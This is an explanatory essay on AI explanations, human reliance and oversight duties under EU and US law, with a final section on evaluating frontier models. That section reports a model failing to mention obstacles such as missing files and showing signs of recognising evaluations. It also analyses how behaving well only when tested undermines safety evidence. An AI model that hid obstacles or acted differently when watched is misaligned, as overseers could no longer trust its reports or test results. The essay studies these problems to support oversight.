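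The participants were online workers paid between $1.00 and $2.50 for an unfamiliar task, and all the mistakes came from one missing interaction. A professional valuer who used the same model every day might notice the problem at once. The researchers used the visible coefficients to work out which apartments the model would overprice, and they say this would have been much harder with an opaque model. Seeing the formula therefore helped the researchers, who had time to search it for faults, even though it hindered participants who had to price one apartment after another.

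### Good at predicting the model, no better at using it

The clear two-predictor model would have scored higher than the opaque eight-predictor model on a test of forward simulation. In the first experiment, people also rated its predictions as 0.25 points more likely to be right, on a five-point scale. But they followed the two models equally closely, and the difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment.

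Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman drew a similar conclusion in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020). A proxy task, such as forward simulation, is an artificial substitute for the decision people would make with the AI's help in practice. In their experiments, neither results on the proxy task nor people's stated trust and preferences predicted results on the decision task.

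People pay attention to different things in the two tasks, which may be part of the reason. A loan officer who has to predict the model's output will study the explanation, because it is her only guide. When she has to decide about an applicant, she already has the output and can ignore the explanation. A bank that wants to know whether explanations improve its lending should therefore measure the officers' decisions, including those where the model is wrong.

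### What explanations add across many studies

Individual experiments on explanations and reliance often conflict. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people predicted incomes. Examples of similar people raised accuracy when the AI was right, while attributions tended to make people follow the AI more when it was wrong. Meta-analyses combine many such studies and usually express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary, to compare different tasks.

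*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of this benefit came from the predictions themselves, since the advantage over people who received the same kind of predictions without explanations was only 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

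Even the small gain is uncertain, because weaker studies reported larger effects:

| Risk of bias in the studies | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| High | 0.28 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| Low | 0.05, not statistically significant |

The gains did not differ significantly between types of explanation. They were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, since a counterfactual, which describes what would change the output, helps little when someone only needs to classify a case quickly.

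The result doesn't directly measure appropriate reliance, because Haag combined scores for overall accuracy. Explanations could leave accuracy almost unchanged because people ignored them, or because they led people to follow more right predictions and more wrong ones, with effects that nearly cancelled out. The average can look the same in both cases, though they call for different remedies.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

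Most of these systems were older than today's generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore built *AutoAnalysis*, a new meta-analysis of generative AI alone. AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and 1,955 results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

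In the newer data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory and did not correct for testing many factors. The systems that gave explanations may also have differed in other ways. And a language model's explanation may help by supplying facts about the task rather than about the model, as the studies of self-explanations suggested.

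People can also trust a model too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a European study led by Karin Dembrower, in which radiologists seemed to give less weight to warnings from AI than to those from a colleague. The researchers feared that this might lead to missed cancers. An explanation that increased trust in the AI could help these radiologists but harm people who already accept too much of its advice.

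### When understanding helped

The averages hide large differences between tasks, and some of these suggest when understanding is useful, such as when it makes decisions cheap to check. Suppose a wrong lending decision costs the bank $5,000 and the model is wrong in 4% of cases. A check that catches every error is worth up to $200 per application, so a $300 full review isn't worthwhile. But if the explanation is "four late payments", an officer can open the credit file and count them. If this costs $5 and catches only a tenth of the errors, it is still worth $20 per application, more than it costs. She couldn't check a SHAP value of 17 points against the file in the same way.

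The evidence for this condition is indirect. The warning about unusual apartments worked partly because anyone could quickly check it by comparing two numbers. The marks on the mammograms showed radiologists where to look, and they could then judge the region themselves. In both cases, people used their knowledge of apartments or cancer to check the output and needed to know very little about the model. Neither study varied how much effort checking took, so the effect could have had other causes.

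Understanding can also help when the person knows something that the model does not. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) discuss an experiment that used the same interface, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Two of the tasks came out very differently:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
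| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Participants came close to this limit on the birds, so they must often have known which answer to choose. On the reviews, they did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

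The same pattern held across the older studies. People and AI together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The pattern may not hold for newer systems, since in the data on generative AI, people gained much less from working with AI when they were already better than it.

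A person who knows something extra about a case also has to know that the model lacks this information, or she may correct for something the prediction already reflects. A loan officer who learns that an applicant has just lost his job should raise the estimated risk if employment isn't among the predictors, but not if the model already has up-to-date information about it. The officer could check this with a plain list of predictors. The same issue arises in Rudin's example of judges who may not know that COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and in the pneumonia case, where the researchers knew about the intensive care but it wasn't in the model's data.

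This kind of understanding requires much less than a grasp of the whole model, but it will rarely help a person who rarely has information the model lacks. In such cases, a bank could let the model decide most applications and send officers only those where they are likely to have better information. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 data, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever did better alone, the people or the model.

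## What oversight requires people to understand

Loan officers help oversee a lending model by reviewing its harder cases. Other people approve the model before the bank uses it, dispute its results, or have the authority to switch it off. Lawmakers increasingly require people in these roles to understand the system, but the roles require different kinds of understanding, and some require very little.

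### Four tasks

A validator who approves a model has to judge whether it will perform well enough on the cases it will be used for. If the test cases resemble those, test results mostly answer this question. The validator needs to know how the predictors relate to the outcome in order to find faults that past records can't show, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia models. The validator needs to know the model's mechanism mainly when they have to rule out every hidden fault, such as a line of code that approves anyone with one exact income.

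An applicant who contests a refusal needs to understand only part of how the predictors relate to the outcome, namely which facts about her counted and whether different facts would have changed the result. The model's mechanism is little use to her. Its accuracy is also little use, because a model that is right about 96% of applicants may still be wrong about her.

A loan officer who has to catch a model's errors needs her own estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, and some reason to think the model leaves out something relevant. A list of the model's predictors may give her that reason. She doesn't need to be able to predict the model's output, because she can already see it.

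Stopping a system usually takes the least knowledge of how it works. The British researchers who raised the threshold of Google's mammography system only had to see that it was flagging too many women. Whoever is responsible for stopping a system needs a warning sign, a limit fixed in advance, and a plan for what happens next, such as having enough radiologists to read the scans. If a system can do serious harm within seconds, watching it is too slow, and people need good predictions of its behaviour before they switch it on. Switching a system back on after a fault amounts to approving it again.

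### "Meaningful information" in EU law

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that computers make alone and that affect them significantly. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

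A court in Vienna asked an expert what a company had to disclose to a woman it had scored. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's, so that she could check this information.

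In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the right to an explanation exists mainly to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A company can't excuse itself by pointing out that its calculations are complicated.

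The judges describe this as a right to an explanation of how "the mechanism" works. They want something much closer to an explanation of how the predictors relate to the outcome. They can't mean every internal step of the computation, because they rejected a full account of those steps as insufficient.

They also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation adequate if it told CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. They allowed this kind of explanation without requiring it, and it resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and co-authors proposed in 2017. It suits someone who wants to contest a decision, but it may hold only for one exact set of facts, which is the weakness that explanation cards are meant to address.

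The words "actually applied" matter because CK had received information about a calculation that didn't match the one used against her. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it obtained the real result. A clear explanation that misdescribes the calculation therefore doesn't satisfy the law. CK can hardly detect such an explanation by herself, though, and the judges did not give her the other customers' scores. If a company argues that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access is incompatible with this requirement.

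Giving the information to a regulator makes practical sense because a regulator with access to the model could change one input at a time and check whether the company's explanation is true. The judgment leaves open whether regulators should run such tests.

### What the AI Act asks, and when

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it.

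*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also include information for explaining or interpreting the output, but only "where applicable". A bank could therefore learn from the instructions when a credit model tends to fail without learning how the model relates income to risk.

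*Article 14*, in the same European Commission edition, deals with the people in charge of a system. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- bring the system to a safe halt

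Most of this concerns the system's behaviour, and none of it clearly requires knowing the mechanism. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. A second check can catch some errors even if neither person understands the system any better.

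*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't require this, but the reasoning in CK's case would support such a requirement.

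Most lenders don't have to follow these rules yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date remained August 2026. Formally, the right to an explanation already exists. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant could successfully invoke Article 86 before December 2027.

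If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a private lender that introduced its credit model in 2026 could stay outside these rules for as long as it made no significant changes to the design, which gives it a reason not to improve the model.

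### Reasons and model checks in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before machine learning became common. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific, principal reasons. Telling an applicant only that she missed the qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders generally list no more than four reasons.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender must give the actual reasons for its decision, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether she had lived somewhere for too short a time. An American applicant can therefore learn which predictors mattered most, but nothing else about the model.

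Regulators expect more understanding inside the bank. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The text itself, titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes several ways to validate a model. Validators examine its conceptual soundness, meaning its design, assumptions and data, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

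Validators may need to evaluate the theory underlying some models. For others, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank can thus choose a method that doesn't involve trying to understand how the predictors relate to the outcome. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by independent experts who know the subject and have enough standing to get a model changed. Standing matters because understanding a fault doesn't improve oversight if the validator can't get anyone to correct it.

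The 2026 guidance is not binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It is therefore better evidence of what regulators consider good practice than of what banks must do.

### One refused loan

Take the applicant with four late payments and an income of $50,000. The lender's logistic model puts her risk at 50%, and the lender refuses everyone at 30% or above. Suppose first that she lives in the EU and that no person reviewed the decision. Sending her the equation in log-odds would probably not be enough. An adequate explanation might be:

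> We estimated your risk from your income and your number of late payments. More late payments raise the estimate, and higher income lowers it. You would have been approved with two late payments instead of four, or with an income of about $92,400.

She can use this to decide whether to contest the refusal. If two of the late payments on her record belong to someone else, correcting the record would lower her risk to 27% and reverse the decision. If only one does, her risk would still be 38%. The lender should also tell her this if she asks, since the explanation doesn't cover three late payments.

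If a loan officer made the final decision, the refused applicant would need to rely on Article 86 of the EU AI Act for an explanation, once it applies. She should then also learn what part the model played. The officer may have refused everyone whose score was above the limit, which leaves the decision to the model, or may have read her whole file and refused her for a different reason.

In the United States, the contents of the letter depend on how the lender selects the principal reasons. The commentary on Regulation B allows several methods, including comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose again that applicants fall into four equal groups, with zero or four late payments and an income of $50,000 or $100,000. The approved group closest to the limit has four late payments and earns $100,000, with a risk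 of 27%. The table shows how much each predictor adds to her log-odds in each comparison.

| Compared with | Late payments | Income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (on average 2 late payments and $75,000) | +1.0 | +0.5 | Late payments |
| Applicants who only just passed (4 late payments and $100,000) | 0 | +1.0 | Income |

Both reasons are true of the same model and the same applicant. A woman who receives the first letter may spend years rebuilding her payment record, while one who receives the second may look for a better-paid job. Neither letter has to mention that either change could be enough. The European explanation includes this in one sentence because it describes what would have changed the decision, without having to rank the causes.

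The bank's validator has a different problem with this refusal, because the bank won't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The validator can check the estimates for people just below the limit by counting defaults. If the estimates are right, about 270 of every 1,000 borrowers with an estimated risk of 27% will default. But the bank doesn't lend to people with an estimated risk of 50%, so the validator can't check their estimates this way unless the bank lends to a few of them as an experiment or has records from a time when its limit was higher. Without such data, the validator has to judge whether the relationship the model learned from approved borrowers plausibly holds for everyone else. Understanding that relationship is therefore more useful for checking refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to contest.

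### Whether the person in charge can do the job

These rules assume that a person who has information about a system and the authority to overrule it will overrule it at the right times. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded from the available experiments that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

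Green proposes that institutions take more responsibility for oversight. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification. Instead of assuming that caseworkers will understand the model, the agency would need to have measured what they do with it.

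The results of the Swedish mammography trial suggest that human oversight can work. The researchers tested the whole procedure, including the people, before recommending it, as Green asks.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) describes a newer experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices.

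Better explanations of single cases might not have helped much. An officer who sees one woman refused can't tell from her file whether the system would have approved a man with the same record. This kind of discrimination shows up in statistics over many decisions, or when someone changes the applicant's gender and runs the model again. A validator can run both checks, so it makes little sense to assign the officer the task of detecting discrimination.

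Even a loan officer who is good at spotting errors can make the results worse if the model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the officer corrects half of them. If she also overturns 3% of the 960 correct decisions, she introduces about 29 new mistakes, and the total rises from 40 to 49. She reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than about 2% of the correct decisions. A bank can check this by recording her overrides and comparing them with what happened later, but only for the loans it granted.

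Article 14 addresses over-reliance by making people aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. This matters because a provider can add a warning to the screen, but the bank, as the deployer, decides how many applications an officer must handle in an hour and whether she has to justify each override. General awareness may also help less than a warning about the particular case, like the one that helped people in the apartment-price experiments.

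### Frontier models and observed behaviour

A credit model has a fixed list of predictors, and a validator may be able to state how each one affects the outcome. Frontier models, the most capable language models, accept almost any text, and nobody can state the full relationship between their inputs and outputs. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks that use these systems have to work out suitable controls from their general risk policies.

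The people who oversee these models rely largely on observed behaviour. Developers test a model in many situations before release and monitor it afterwards. They also study its internals, but the methods for doing so are still far from giving a full account. In the CHIVE study, tools that read activations did not improve predictions of ordinary behaviour.

In November 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it scored about the same as its predecessor on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. From these results, a company that plans to give the model similar work can learn to check for unreported obstacles without needing to know why the model leaves them out.

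The system card, OpenAI's report on the model's testing, also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. This weakens the card's other findings because a language model, unlike an X-ray network, may respond to cues that it is being tested.

If a model completes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, evaluators can normally be 95% confident that it would misbehave in at most about three in 1,000 similar situations. But suppose the model recognised 800 of the tests and would behave well whenever it recognised one. Then only the other 200 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit for those situations rises to about 15 in 1,000. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests would give no limit for such situations. Evaluators can't correct for this precisely because they can't be sure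 they have detected every case of recognition.

A model that shows signs of recognizing a test might have behaved the same way without recognizing it, so the signs don't prove that recognition improved its behaviour. To find out whether it did, researchers need tests the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside the model about what caused its behaviour. Explaining the mechanism would be valuable here even if it didn't improve predictions of ordinary behaviour.

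METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered the same limits when it reviewed a claim by another developer, Anthropic, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In its October 2026 review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on their training or the safeguards around them. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

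The distinction is sensible because behaviour is better evidence about abilities than about aims. If a model repeatedly fails at tasks much easier than the ones a catastrophe would require, it is unlikely to cause that catastrophe, whatever its aims. This assumes the model was trying to succeed. Good conduct is harder to interpret, since a model with bad aims could have reasons to behave well while people are watching.

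METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models often pass too. Suppose evaluators initially think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones would pass their tests. A pass then lowers the chance of danger only to about 8.6%. If just 10% of dangerous models would pass, it would fall to about 1.2%. Evaluators can estimate how often dangerous models would pass by building models with known faults and checking whether their tests find them, but these faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

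Developers also have to make the argument that a model is too limited to cause serious harm again for each more capable model, whereas a bank can keep a validated credit model for years if its customers stay much the same. Once a model can cause serious harm, overseers have to rely instead on its safeguards and its aims, for which METR found weaker evidence.
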